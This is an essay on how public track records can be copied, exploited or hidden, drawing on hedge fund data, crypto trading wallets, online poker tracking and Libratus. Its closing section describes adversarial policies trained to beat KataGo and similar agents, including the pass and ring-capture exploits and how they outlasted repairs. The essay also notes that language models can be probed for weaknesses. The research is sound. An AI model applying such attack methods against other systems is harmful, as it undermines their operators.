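Researchers disagree about whether hedge funds that report to databases do better than those that don't. *Out of the Dark* (Aiken, Clifford and Ellis, 2013) obtained the returns of non-reporting funds from the public filings of other funds that had invested in them, and found that funds in the databases did better. *Inferring Reporting-Related Biases in Hedge Fund Databases from Hedge Fund Equity Holdings* (Agarwal, Fos and Jiang, 2013) used Form 13F to compare the stock holdings of both groups. Funds in the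 databases did better on one measure, but there was no significant difference on others. *The Hedge Fund Industry Is Bigger (and Has Performed Better) Than You Think* (Barth, Joenväärä and colleagues, 2020) used Form PF, a confidential report that private fund advisers file with regulators, and found that funds missing from the databases earned more, even after adjusting for risk.

All three could be right. If the silent group contains both the best and the worst funds, its average depends on how many of each a data source includes. Form 13F covers only part of what a hedge fund owns. Form PF leaves out small advisers, whose funds probably include many of the silent failures. The SEC has proposed raising the threshold for Form PF from $150 million to $1 billion, which would leave out many more. Comparing how widely results vary within each group would be a better test than comparing averages.

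When funds start and stop reporting is more informative. Agarwal, Fos and Jiang found that funds tended to start reporting after a run of good results that didn't continue, and that after funds stopped reporting, their returns got worse and clients withdrew money. So some silence does hide bad news. But a fund that has all the money it can use has little reason to advertise, however good it is. Fear of copying probably matters less here than it does for holdings, because people can learn very little from a monthly return about which shares to buy.

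A fund can also be secretive towards its own clients. Gorovyy, Kelly and Kuzmina (2021), in *Does Secrecy Signal Skill?*, studied this using the internal records of a firm that invests in hedge funds. Secretive funds did better than open funds with similar strategies when markets were doing well, and worse during the financial crisis, which looks more like the result of extra risk than of extra skill. Clients who have promised confidentiality are also less of a threat to a fund's trading secrets than the public is, so the risk of being copied isn't enough to justify hiding holdings from them.

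## What happens when anyone can follow a trader's account?

A hedge fund can hold a stock for more than four months before it has to publish the purchase on Form 13F. On the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid, a trade becomes public in about a tenth of a second, and anyone can also see every earlier trade from the same account. Hyperliquid records its trades on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can download. The ledger identifies each account by a wallet address, a fixed string of characters. It doesn't give the owner's name, and one person can hold many addresses.

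Hyperliquid and Polymarket both keep public records of their trades, and software can watch a chosen wallet on either exchange and place the same trades automatically. People use Hyperliquid to trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset such as Bitcoin and never expire. They use Polymarket to bet on events. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 35 cents implies roughly a 35% chance. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) counts 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million wallets between November 2022 and March 2026.

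### Skilled wallets stay recognisable

In Kyle's model, the insider makes money because market makers can't tell her orders from anybody else's. On Hyperliquid, market makers can tell traders' orders apart a moment after each trade. In *Public Trader Identity*, Zhai (2026) examined whether skilled traders still do well there, using 14.3 million aggressive orders that 147,113 wallets placed in July 2026. An aggressive order accepts a price that somebody else has posted. The person who posted the price, often a market maker, loses money if the market then moves in the aggressive trader's favor.

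Zhai scored each order by how far the price moved in its favour over the next ten seconds. If a wallet buys Bitcoin at a market price of $100,000 and the price is $100,020 ten seconds later, the order scores 2 basis points, or 0.02%. A wallet's score is the average of its order scores over ten days, with larger orders counting for more. In the three busiest markets, 2,314 wallets placed enough orders in the first ten days of July to get a score.

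The wallets kept much of their ranking over the next ten days, with a correlation of 0.52 between the two periods, where 1 would mean an identical order. Scores over so short a period contain a lot of luck, and Zhai estimates that even perfectly stable skill would have produced a correlation of only about 0.67. The top tenth, 231 wallets, averaged 2.6 basis points in the first period and 2.2 in the second. Most of the others stayed close to zero.

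A gain of 2.2 basis points, or $2.20 on a $10,000 order, is large compared with what a market maker earns on a trade. She earns about half the gap between the buying and selling prices, which averages well under 1 basis point in these markets. If she trades with a top wallet, she is soon down by several times what she earned.

The histories also helped to predict prices. Zhai forecast the price change over the next second from prices, posted orders and trades without any names attached, then added what the top 231 wallets were doing. This raised the share of price variation that the forecast explained from 10.9% to 12.3%, and from 19.5% to 20.7% with a more flexible statistical model. The top wallets are unusually large and active, so Zhai repeated the test with 200 groups of equally active wallets that had lower scores. The gain from the top 231 wallets was 1.6 times the largest gain from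 any of those groups.

This information quickly loses predictive value. It improved the simpler forecast by 19% at a fifth of a second but by only 3% at thirty seconds. Zhai did not test whether anyone could trade on it profitably after fees and delays. A high score isn't proof of private information, since a wallet that keeps buying pushes the price up by itself.

Most of the top wallets kept trading even though they were so easy to recognise. About 91% of them traded again in the second period, compared with 87% of all scored wallets. Huddart and colleagues' theory predicts that they would add noise to their trades, but any noise they add is too little to hide their skill. Speed may explain why they don't need more. A trader whose information pays off within ten seconds can finish before anybody reacts, whereas someone who needs weeks to build a position has much more to lose from being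 followed.

### Announcing an order in advance

Market makers who can't tell which traders are informed have to charge everyone for the losses the informed ones cause. An uninformed trader, such as a fund selling to meet client withdrawals, would therefore like to prove that it has no private information. In *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, Admati and Pfleiderer (1991) studied traders who announce the size of an order before placing it. They found that announcing usually lowers a trader's costs, because market makers learn that the order doesn't reflect private information and other people have time to prepare to take the other side.

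Once traders have announced their harmless orders, the remaining orders look more suspicious and may get worse prices. But announcements may also attract more people to the market, which helps all traders. An announcer risks front-running, in which others buy first and sell to her at a higher price.

Large traders rarely announce their orders, so for a long time this was hard to test. But Hyperliquid offers an order type that splits a large trade into small pieces and places one every 30 seconds, for anything from five minutes to a day. The direction, total size and duration are public from the start. Barone and Lillo (2026), in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, compared 465,000 of these announced orders with 4.3 million unannounced ones, which they reconstructed from runs of at least ten trades by one address in the same direction, each less than half an hour apart. The data cover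 199 markets and about 550,000 addresses from July 2025 to March 2026.

Announced orders moved the price less than comparable unannounced ones, by about 10 basis points when they finished and about 5 after the price had settled. The saving on the average price paid is smaller than 10 basis points, because the early pieces trade before the price has moved far. Barone and Lillo found little sign of front-running. In the second or two between an announcement and the first trade, the price moved against the order by only about 0.1 basis points. While an announced order was running, other traders started 9–11% fewer large orders in the same direction, and more money was on offer on the side the order needed.

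Traders choose which orders to announce, and presumably they announce the ones that aren't based on private information. The lasting price effect of announced orders was still about 7 basis points smaller when they were compared with the same trader's unannounced orders. But that comparison only controls for differences between traders, not between orders, so an informed trader who began announcing every order because of these results might save nothing.

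Few traders seem tempted to announce their orders. About 93% of the unannounced orders came from traders who had never announced one. Barone and Lillo cannot say why so many traders pass up the discount, though some probably have information to protect. An announced order takes at least five minutes, which is a long time for someone expecting news to break.

The orders that stayed unannounced did not become detectably more expensive. But announced orders made up only 3.8% of the volume, and at that level the theory predicts an extra cost of about 0.4 basis points, which is too small for the test to detect. If most uninformed traders began announcing their orders, the rest might well notice the extra cost.

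A public address can also make an announcement more believable, because other traders can look up its history. If an address keeps announcing purchases just before good news, they can stop giving it good prices. Barone and Lillo raise this possibility but leave it for later work. If they are right, a long record of harmless trades is worth money to a trader with no special skill, and a skilled trader would want to keep her informed trades away from the address that gets good prices.

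### When an exchange removes the names

The Paris stock exchange provides a test in the other direction. On April 23, 2001, it stopped showing brokerage firms which firm had posted each order waiting in the market. *Does Anonymity Matter in Electronic Limit Order Markets?* (Foucault, Moinas and Theissen, 2007) found that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed after the change, which made trading cheaper. The size of the gap also predicted upcoming price movements less well. The exchange changed the rule for everyone at once, so there was no control group, but the narrowing remained after the researchers adjusted for volatility and trading volume.

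The 2005 version of the paper attributes the result to bluffing. Some dealers know when a large price move is likely, and they post cautious prices to protect themselves. Rivals who can see who these dealers are treat their caution as a warning and stay out. The informed dealers therefore sometimes post cautious prices when no move is coming, so that nobody undercuts them. Bluffing works less well when rivals can't tell who posted a price, so the dealers do less of it and offer better prices. The model predicts this improvement only if few dealers are informed. If many are, removing the names widens the gap between buying and selling prices.

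The Paris and Hyperliquid results are compatible because they concern different kinds of traders. The hidden names in Paris belonged to firms that posted prices and waited, while the announced orders on Hyperliquid accept prices that others have posted. According to Foucault and colleagues, most earlier research had found that hiding the identities of traders who accept posted prices makes markets worse. So showing who is behind an order can help an uninformed trader get a fair price, but it can also help an informed dealer scare off competition.

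Hyperliquid's traders may also mind being watched less than most traders do. Over the period that Barone and Lillo studied, Binance, a conventional exchange that doesn't publish its customers' trading histories, handled almost nine times as much trading in perpetual futures as Hyperliquid. Anyone who wants to keep a record private can trade there, so we can learn little from the skilled wallets that remain visible on Hyperliquid about the traders who most want to hide their records.

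### One bettor, several accounts

People who trade in public can still split their activity across several addresses. A French trader who called himself Théo did this on Polymarket in 2024. In August he began betting on Donald Trump to win the US presidential election through an account named Fredi9999, spreading his purchases over days and weeks to avoid pushing up the price. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview that To Vima republished, that other traders began to back away from quoting prices when Fredi9999 was buying. In September and October he opened three more accounts to obscure what he was doing.

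He also kept many of his bets small. *The French 'whale' who made massive pro-Trump bets* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that one of the accounts, Theo4, placed more than 450 bets in ten hours, some for as little as $5.

The disguise lasted a few weeks. The ledger showed that money for all four accounts had come from the same cryptocurrency exchange, and the Journal wrote about them on October 18. Polymarket then contacted Théo, who agreed not to "open further accounts without notice", according to Fortune (2024). After the election, the analysis firm Chainalysis linked nine accounts to him, with a total profit of almost $79 million, according to CryptoSlate's *French trader netted $79 million from Donald Trump wagers on Polymarket*. Bloomberg counted 11, a figure The Daily Beast repeated. If either count is right, at least five accounts escaped public notice until the betting was over.

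Théo was new to political betting, so he had no record of skill to hide. Other traders had noticed that his Fredi9999 account kept buying and would probably pay more if they waited. His new accounts hid how much he still wanted to buy. A fund hides the same thing when it keeps a half-built position off Form 13F. The case shows that splitting trades across accounts can be useful on a public ledger, but it isn't an example of a proven winner escaping copiers.

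A trader who splits her business among unconnected addresses pays higher fees, because Hyperliquid charges less to accounts that have traded more in the previous two weeks. She can open sub-accounts, but the exchange publishes which main account they belong to. When Barone and Lillo grouped sub-accounts with their owners, their results on who announced orders hardly changed, but they could not group addresses whose owners had kept them separate.

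### New wallets that win

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* looks at Polymarket wallets that may belong to people with inside information. The Collective studied longshot bets, which it defined as at least $2,500 staked at 35 cents or less. It gave the name Orcas to wallets that bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of their longshots. Its press release, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, reports 152 Orcas that were active in military markets and had won more than $8 million between them. More than half of the Orcas placed their first longshot within two days of opening the account.

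The Orcas' average return was 132%, but most of that follows from how the Collective chose them. Anyone who pays 35 cents a share and wins three out of four equal bets makes 114%. Some of the wallets may also have been lucky. A gambler who places two bets, each with a 35% chance, wins both about one time in eight, and the Collective had 12,355 wallets to choose from. Its earlier finding that more than half of all longshots on military markets won is harder to explain by luck, since the prices implied that at most 35% would, although many of those bets were probably on the same few events.

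If the Orcas are insiders, they may be hiding from the law rather than from copiers. An official who bets on a military strike has good reason to avoid any account that people could connect to them. Insiders may also have only one secret to bet on, and so have no record of skill to protect. A new wallet with one large win is therefore poor evidence that skilled traders split their records to avoid being copied.

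Finding the account's owner may not be enough to convict them. In OPB's *A Polymarket trader made $300,000 betting on Biden's pardons* (2026), the law professor Joshua Mitts points out that prosecutors would still have to prove who misused the information and how they got it.

Using a new wallet doesn't seem to keep followers away. In markets on major military events, Orcas bet first, and large traders and automated wallets followed. The Collective describes this pattern around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, and thinks the later traders were watching the ledger for signs of inside information. They could also have been responding to the price or the news. If they were copying, they didn't need a track record, because a new account that stakes thousands of dollars on an unlikely attack is suspicious enough on its own. An insider who has already bought everything she wants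 loses nothing when others follow, but her bets may do great harm to the army whose plans she has given away, since a foreign intelligence service can read the same ledger.

Investigators also use that ledger, which is how the Collective found the Orcas. The trail often ends at a company that pools money from thousands of customers. Only someone with the legal power to demand the company's records can then identify the owner.

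### Does copying pay?

Several companies rank wallets by past profit so customers can follow the best ones. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) examined whether this works on Polymarket. Of 1.54 million wallets active in 2026, about 69% had lost money, and the top 1% had made 89% of all profits. Among 1,101 wallets with promising records, those that made money one week had 2.6 times the odds of making money the next. Much of that difference came from wallets with no profit or loss in the earlier week. With those wallets excluded, the best model was only slightly better than chance at telling the next week's winners from its losers.

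Jia and Sun then built a system to copy such wallets. It placed orders of about $1 within five minutes of the original trade and paid at most 5 cents a share more than the original buyer had. In October 2026 it made 20 purchases with real money and lost $3.04 of the $20.36 it spent. A simulation of 283 purchases made $44.18, but a single bet on the cryptocurrency Ether earned $56.07, so the other purchases lost money overall.

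The delay explains little of the real-money loss. The typical copy went through about two minutes after the original and cost 1 cent more per share, and 13 of the 20 cost more than the original buyer had paid. At the prices in Jia and Sun's examples, that adds up to roughly 20 cents across the 20 bets. Most of the rest came from losing bets. With so few bets, this could easily be bad luck, but the choice of wallets may also have contributed. Of the ten wallets that Jia and Sun list as examples, four had lost money overall in the category where the system was copying them, one of them more than $2 million. The $1 orders were also too small to move the price, but hundreds of people copying the same wallet would move it.

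Followers on Hyperliquid face a different risk, because traders there can borrow to make larger bets, and when a copied trader loses everything, so do the copiers. In *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, Peng (2026) tracked 10,395 accounts from the exchange's public leaderboard that had at some point held at least $25,000. Over the next eleven months, about a quarter of them lost most of their money through trading and didn't recover, not counting those that collapsed on three days when the whole market fell. Peng chose the accounts by size rather than past returns, so the best performers may have been safer.

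A trader's behaviour gave little warning that the account was about to fall. Peng looked for signs such as heavier borrowing, adding to losing positions, or giving up automatic limits on losses. These signs came before the fall began in only 9% of cases, and in 69% they never appeared. About 65% of the sharp falls in account value were withdrawals, which a follower who looked only at the balance would have mistaken for losses.

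These results suggest that copying trades from a public ledger is less profitable than the advertised rankings imply. Neither study measured what the original traders lost, so copying may still hurt them. A copier can raise the price for a trader who is still buying, even if the copier also ends up losing money.

### AI models with public wallets

In October 2025, the AI lab Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, in a contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says the models traded on numerical market data with no human intervention. The lab wanted a test that models couldn't pass by memorising the answers, as they can with published benchmarks. Anyone could follow the trading, because the wallet addresses were on X and Nof1's website showed recent trades.

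Blockworks published the balances after about two and a half days, and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances from November 3. The last column shows what a follower would have gained or lost by copying each model between those dates, at the same prices and in the same proportions.

| Model | After 2½ days | Final balance | Follower's result |
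|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $13,553 | $10,489 | −23% |
| Grok 4 | $13,085 | $4,208 | −68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $12,347 | $5,799 | −53% |
| Qwen3 Max | $10,716 | $12,231 | +14% |
| GPT-5 | $7,189 | $4,126 | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $6,708 | $5,445 | −19% |

Someone who had split their money equally among the three early leaders would have lost almost half of it. The eventual winner was in fourth place when the first balances came out. One short contest is weak evidence of how well these models could trade, and even weaker evidence about their successors, but it shows how poorly a few days of results can predict later ones.

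Nobody appears to have published evidence on whether other traders copied the six wallets or traded against them. The models' losses don't show whether anyone did, because bad trading alone could explain them. Zhai's method could provide a better test. If other traders were reacting to the models, the trades that followed a model's order should look different from those that followed similar orders from wallets nobody was watching.

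## When can a poker opponent use your record against you?

Poker players worry about targeting, because an opponent who has watched enough of their hands can work out their habits and choose the replies that beat them. A follower on Hyperliquid can copy a good trade because everybody there trades the same Bitcoin, but copying a poker player's last bet is useless because the cards change with every hand. Game theory explains fairly precisely when targeting is possible.

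### Strategies that are safe to publish

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Each player has a minimax strategy, which gives the best average result he can guarantee against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose among the three moves at random, with equal probability. A player could announce this strategy and lose nothing, because every reply to it breaks even on average. He only has to keep his next move secret, just as a poker player who publishes how often he bluffs still has to hide his cards.

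Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who knows this will always play paper, winning 40% of games and losing 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 points per game. That gain is the strategy's exploitability, the most an opponent who knows the strategy can win on average. *Student of Games* (2021), which describes a program that plays chess and poker, uses exploitability to measure how close a strategy is to perfect defence.

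An opponent can therefore use your record against you only if you depart from the minimax strategy, but in poker everybody does. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points (Brown and Sandholm, 2017), far too many for anyone to work out that strategy exactly.

Good players also depart from minimax on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, minimax only breaks even against somebody who always plays rock, while always playing paper wins every game. Breaking even is not enough in online poker, because the room takes a commission, called rake, from most pots. *Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2014) found that only 32% of accounts at a large online room were ahead after rake. So a professional has to exploit other players' mistakes, and each adjustment he makes to do so can create a weakness in his own play.

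The minimax guarantee also fails with three or more players. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Three players are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced, for example at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. But every spot on the ring belongs to some equilibrium, so if each player follows a different one, a player who picks 12 o'clock can find the others at 11 and 1.

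An equilibrium also doesn't protect a poker player from two opponents who change their strategies together. They may both gain at his expense, and they can plan this more easily if they know his strategy. But a record can also help a player in such games. The lemonade seller would do better if the others knew that he always stood at 12 o'clock.

Programs have done well without the guarantee. Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player hold'em with a strategy that didn't adapt to its opponents. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales entered an exact equilibrium strategy against ten students' programs in a simplified poker game, and it came first (*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, 2018). Neither strategy was tested against opponents working together.

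### Finding a leak

Poker players call an exploitable habit a leak. Suppose a player folds, or gives up the hand, 60% of the time when somebody bets as much as is already in the pot. An opponent makes this bet with a hand that is sure to lose if the player calls. He wins the pot six times in ten and loses a bet of the same size four times in ten, so each bluff earns

0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the pot

If the player folded exactly half the time, the bluff would earn nothing, and he could tell everyone how often he folds.

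The opponent has to estimate the folding rate from the n pot-sized bets he has seen the player face. The standard error of his estimate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n). The table compares a player who has used one name with a player who has split the same record evenly across four.

| | One name | Each of four names |
|---|---|---|
| Pot-sized bets faced | 100 | 25 |
| Folds | 60 | 15 |
| Standard error | 0.049 | 0.098 |
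| Chance that someone who folds half the time would fold at least this often | 3% | 21% |

If a player uses one name, their folding rate is two standard errors above one half, which is enough for an opponent to detect that they fold too often. If they split the same hands evenly across four names, the rate under each name is only one standard error above one half, and a fifth of players who don't have this habit would show a rate at least that high.

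But an opponent doesn't need proof before he bluffs. If he bluffs everyone who has folded more than half the time, he will bluff a player who folds 60% of the time in 97% of cases after 100 observations and 85% after 25. The smaller sample hurts him mainly because he will also bluff 15% of the players who fold only 40% of the time, compared with 2% after 100 observations, and each of those bluffs costs him 0.2 of the pot. Splitting a record protects a player, but less than the standard errors suggest.

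A player can also use his record to set a trap. He folds too often until his opponents start bluffing, then calls. Ganzfried and colleagues warn that programs designed to exploit opponents can be deceived this way.

### Tracking software

If a player faces a pot-sized bet once every 50 hands, an opponent needs 5,000 hands to see this happen 100 times. Few people could remember that much, but online rooms let players save a text record of each hand (a hand history). Programs such as PokerTracker and Hold'em Manager turn these files into statistics and show them next to each opponent's name during play, in what players call a heads-up display (HUD). Ivan Potocki, an editor at the poker site Beat The Fish, writes that most professionals came to use a HUD, and that some bought databases of hundreds of thousands of hands to get larger samples.

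Several companies collected such hands with software that watched the tables. Sharing hands gives each opponent a larger record of a player, the opposite of what happens when the player splits that record over several names. If four opponents have each seen a player face 25 pot-sized bets, they can pool their files and each have 100 to study.

The same statistics help regulars decide whom to play. A player who enters too many pots and loses steadily is worth waiting for, and software can pick him out. RedStar Poker's *Prohibited software during poker games* lists a feature, now banned at its tables, that automatically marked each player as a "fish" (a weak player) or a "reg" (a regular). Sensible opponents who see a strong player's record leave when he sits down.

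### How quickly skill shows

Potter van Loon and colleagues bought their data from one of the companies that watched tables. They had 456 million observations, each of one player in one hand, from October 2009 to September 2010. They ranked everyone who played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, then checked how the same accounts did in the next six.

Average winnings were a poor guide to later results. Of the players in the top tenth who kept playing, 13.6% were in the top tenth again, but 12.3% fell to the bottom tenth. Players with few hands or a wild style can easily land at either extreme by luck. When the team adjusted for the number of hands and how much results varied, 20.7% of the top tenth stayed there and only 5.4% fell to the bottom tenth. Of the best 1%, about a third finished in the top tenth.

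The team then drew random hands from the later results of the best 1% and the worst 1%. After 1,471 hands, the better group was ahead 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from luck alone. The same statistics imply about 91% after 6,000 hands. If a top player splits 6,000 hands evenly over four names, each name has a record of only 1,500 hands, which would be ahead of a bottom player's record of the same length about 75% of the time.

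A player's style becomes clear in fewer hands than his skill does. Potter van Loon and colleagues measured how often players entered a hand and how often they bet or raised instead of calling. These rates contain relatively little error because players make these choices so often. They only weakly predict who will win, but an opponent looking for a recurring mistake to exploit doesn't need to know whether the player is winning. Bookmakers use a similar shortcut when they judge a customer by the odds he takes instead of by his profits.

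The researchers treated every account as a separate player because the rules allow each person only one account. Anyone who broke that rule would appear in the data as several players with shorter, less reliable records.

### Isildur1 and the bought hands

In late 2009 an unknown Swede called Isildur1, later identified as Viktor Blom, was playing for very high stakes on the site Full Tilt Poker. On December 8, Brian Hastings, a student at Cornell, won $4.2 million from him in about five hours. According to Card Player's *Full Tilt Poker Suspends Brian Townsend*, Hastings told ESPN that most of the credit belonged to his friend Brian Townsend, who had analysed a database of Isildur1's hands and worked out what he tended to hold in certain situations. The two had discussed the results with a third professional, Cole South.

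Full Tilt's rules prohibited players from compiling information on others beyond what they had observed in their own games. Townsend, whom Full Tilt sponsored, admitted he had added 30,000 acquired hands to about 20,000 of his own. That would have cut the standard errors of his estimates of Isildur1's habits by about 37%. He said he alone had broken the rules, and that anyone watching the games could have collected the same information. Full Tilt took away his sponsored status for a month.

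Critics suspected that the three friends had pooled their hand histories. Hastings denied this in a 2012 Card Player interview, *Brian Hastings Discusses Legendary Heads Up Match With Viktor Isildur1 Blom*. He said Townsend had bought the 30,000 hands from the site PokerTableRatings and never passed them on, but had emailed his friends notes on Isildur1's general tendencies. If so, Hastings was within the rules, though a few good notes may help a player more than the hand histories they were based on.

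Hastings also said in 2012 that the game plan was overrated, because he was playing six tables and had little time to think. This seems to conflict with what he told ESPN, and after the scandal he had a reason to play down Townsend's help. But he was right that the match proves little. He estimated that he and Blom had played only about 5,000 hands against each other in total, in a game where luck causes very large swings. Card Player reported that Isildur1 won more than $550,000 from him in a rematch soon afterwards.

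Hastings said he thought Blom was very good at no-limit hold'em but still raw at pot-limit Omaha, a related game in which players hold four cards. He recalled that he and some others had been avoiding Blom at hold'em, so he chose Omaha, where he won the $4.2 million. Blom's good record had driven opponents away from his best game. Keeping his real name secret didn't help, because everybody could see the hands he had played as Isildur1.

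### What the rooms did

PokerStars, like Full Tilt, let players track their own games but banned information from any other source. Card Player's *Datamining Site Setback As Action Taken By PokerStars* reports that PokerTableRatings stopped collecting hands from the site after PokerStars threatened legal action. By 2015, the PokerStars policy *Third Party Tools and Services* banned any tool that relied on a central database of player profiles, and banned watching games to build one.

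Such bans are hard to enforce, because a room can't easily see what a player has bought. Townsend's purchase came to light only after his friend praised him in an interview, and Hastings says that many people bought hands and that Full Tilt had never punished anyone for it. Technical barriers can work for a while. In February 2010 a software change made collection harder, and the monthly number of observations in Potter van Loon and colleagues' data temporarily fell from 57.9 million to 17.3 million. Even under a perfect ban, regulars would still have files on everybody they had played, and those files are far larger than a casual player's.

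Another site, Cake Poker, let players change their screen names, so strong players could get opponents again and weak ones could escape opponents who targeted them. Many skilled regulars opposed the idea because they profited from the records they had built up on opponents and needed them to play many tables at once. Each would presumably have liked to change his own name while everyone else kept theirs. Regulators were also wary, since cheats at the sites Absolute Poker and UltimateBet had used name changes to avoid detection.

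Bovada went further in 2011 and made its tables anonymous, so that nobody could follow a player from one session to the next. Unibet and the Microgaming network later did the same. According to Potocki, the rooms were trying to keep casual players, who felt that people with tracking software were cheating them. The games depend on casual players' money. But rooms also need regulars, who pay a lot of rake. In Potter van Loon and colleagues' data, the most active 1% of players accounted for 58.5% of all hands played. Potocki says that PokerStars and America's Cardroom kept allowing displays largely because they feared losing regulars.

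Anonymity makes some kinds of cheating harder for players to spot. Colluders secretly work together at the same table, for example by telling each other their cards. Potocki writes that regular players exposed several large collusion rings by noticing odd patterns in the colluders' statistics. Long records can also help expose bots, which are programs that play without a human. Two accounts run by the same bot should fold and raise at nearly the same rates in many situations, but nobody can check this without many hands from both.

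A room with anonymous tables still has complete records, including the cards that players never showed, so it has better evidence of cheating than its customers ever had. But outsiders can no longer check whether the room uses that evidence. That check matters because, as Potocki points out, Absolute Poker and UltimateBet were slow to act in 2007 even after players had warned them. He thinks getting rid of displays would do more harm than good, but he gives no figures showing that anonymous rooms have more cheating.

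Poker rooms still differ on whether players can track their opponents. Bovada and Ignition offer anonymous tables, according to Card Player's *Best Online Poker Sites to Play for Real Money in 2026* (2026). PokerStars allows tracking displays, according to a comparison of sites by EJAW (2026), and so does America's Cardroom, according to PokerInfluencers' *ACR Poker Review* (2026). PokerInfluencers' *GGPoker Review* says GGPoker bans outside displays but provides a built-in one with basic statistics, which narrows the gap between regulars and casual players without hiding anyone's name. Card Player and EJAW disagree on whether partypoker and 888poker allow tracking.

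### Repairing a leak overnight

A player who can't hide a weakness may still be able to fix it before opponents profit much from it. In January 2017, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four professionals over 20 days. *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017) reports that the professionals shared notes every day on weaknesses they could all exploit. Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm worked, also gave them the data on the hands each night. Together they gained about 6,000 hands a day to study, compared with 1,500 for one player alone. This halved the standard error of their estimates for any weakness that all four could test.

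After six days, the four professionals playing the poker AI Libratus were within $50,000 of the lead, in play money. Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) reports that they then agreed to reraise on every hand, because their analysis suggested that Libratus would respond badly. They lost heavily, though two of them partly blamed bad luck. They also had to play without their usual displays of opponents' statistics. Daniel McAulay, one of the four, said they were never sure during play whether Libratus had started folding less, and had to wait until the evening to check a larger sample. He said the delay cost them a lot of money.

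Libratus had weaknesses because its makers had simplified the game. Early in a hand, it treated a bet of an unfamiliar size as the nearest size it had prepared for, so the professionals could look for sizes that it handled badly. Each night a program picked out sizes they had used often that were far from any Libratus had prepared for, and calculated proper responses on a supercomputer. Sandholm said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* that the program patched the top three weaknesses each night. Jimmy Chou, one of the professionals, complained that every weakness they found was gone the next day.

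Brown and Sandholm mostly didn't try to exploit the professionals' mistakes, since that would have created new weaknesses in Libratus's play. They used the professionals' bets to find gaps in Libratus's strategy and fixed them in ways that worked against any opponent. They also had Libratus randomly raise or lower its bet sizes by up to 8% in the later rounds, so that the professionals kept facing unfamiliar bets.

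Libratus won by $1,766,250 in chips, or about 15 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. The margin was far too large to be luck, but it doesn't show how much the repairs contributed. Libratus had led from the first day, before there was anything to repair, and it had already beaten the strongest earlier poker program. Overnight repair also works only on weaknesses that a few hours of calculation can fix, and researchers have since found weaknesses in Go programs that were much harder to remove.

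## Can an AI system be copied or attacked through what it shows?

The four poker professionals who played Libratus had to play thousands of hands to test how it responded to unusual bets. Someone who downloads a Go program can show it any position, as often as they like, and see its answer each time. Commercial language models are nearly as easy to question. An opponent can use the answers to look for weaknesses, and a rival company can use them to train its own model.

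### Beating a champion without playing well

An adversarial policy is a program trained to beat one particular opponent. Most strong game programs learn by playing against themselves, which makes them better at the game in general. To train an adversarial policy, researchers freeze the opponent, let a new program play it repeatedly, and reward the new program for winning. The new program learns to exploit that opponent's mistakes but learns very little about the game in general. Its win rate gives a minimum for the opponent's exploitability, since a better attacker might win more often.

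Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They could give its neural network any position and see which moves it favoured, but they couldn't look inside the network. Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo's look-ahead was switched off. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

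The team then added a rule against early passing and trained a second adversary, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

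Human amateurs can beat this adversary, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. An ordinary rating can't represent this because it ranks all players in a single order. KataGo had been public since 2019, but as far as the team knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Its excellent record against normal opponents didn't reveal them.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar gap in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against a program that had learned to beat them, but the comparison uses one training run for each defence. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an agent in a coin-collecting game scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with an adversary that was not simply sabotaging the game. The agent had learned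 to expect others to step around it clockwise.

### Repairs that didn't last

Libratus's makers could fix its worst weaknesses overnight. KataGo's developers began training it to resist the ring attack in December 2022, by starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version trained this way. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, increasing its total training by about half, and it won 47% of games against the same version, which was now searching more deeply.

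Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later repairs to KataGo, including one of their own, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For their own repair, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The adversary in each row of the table had trained against a repaired KataGo.

| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
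|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
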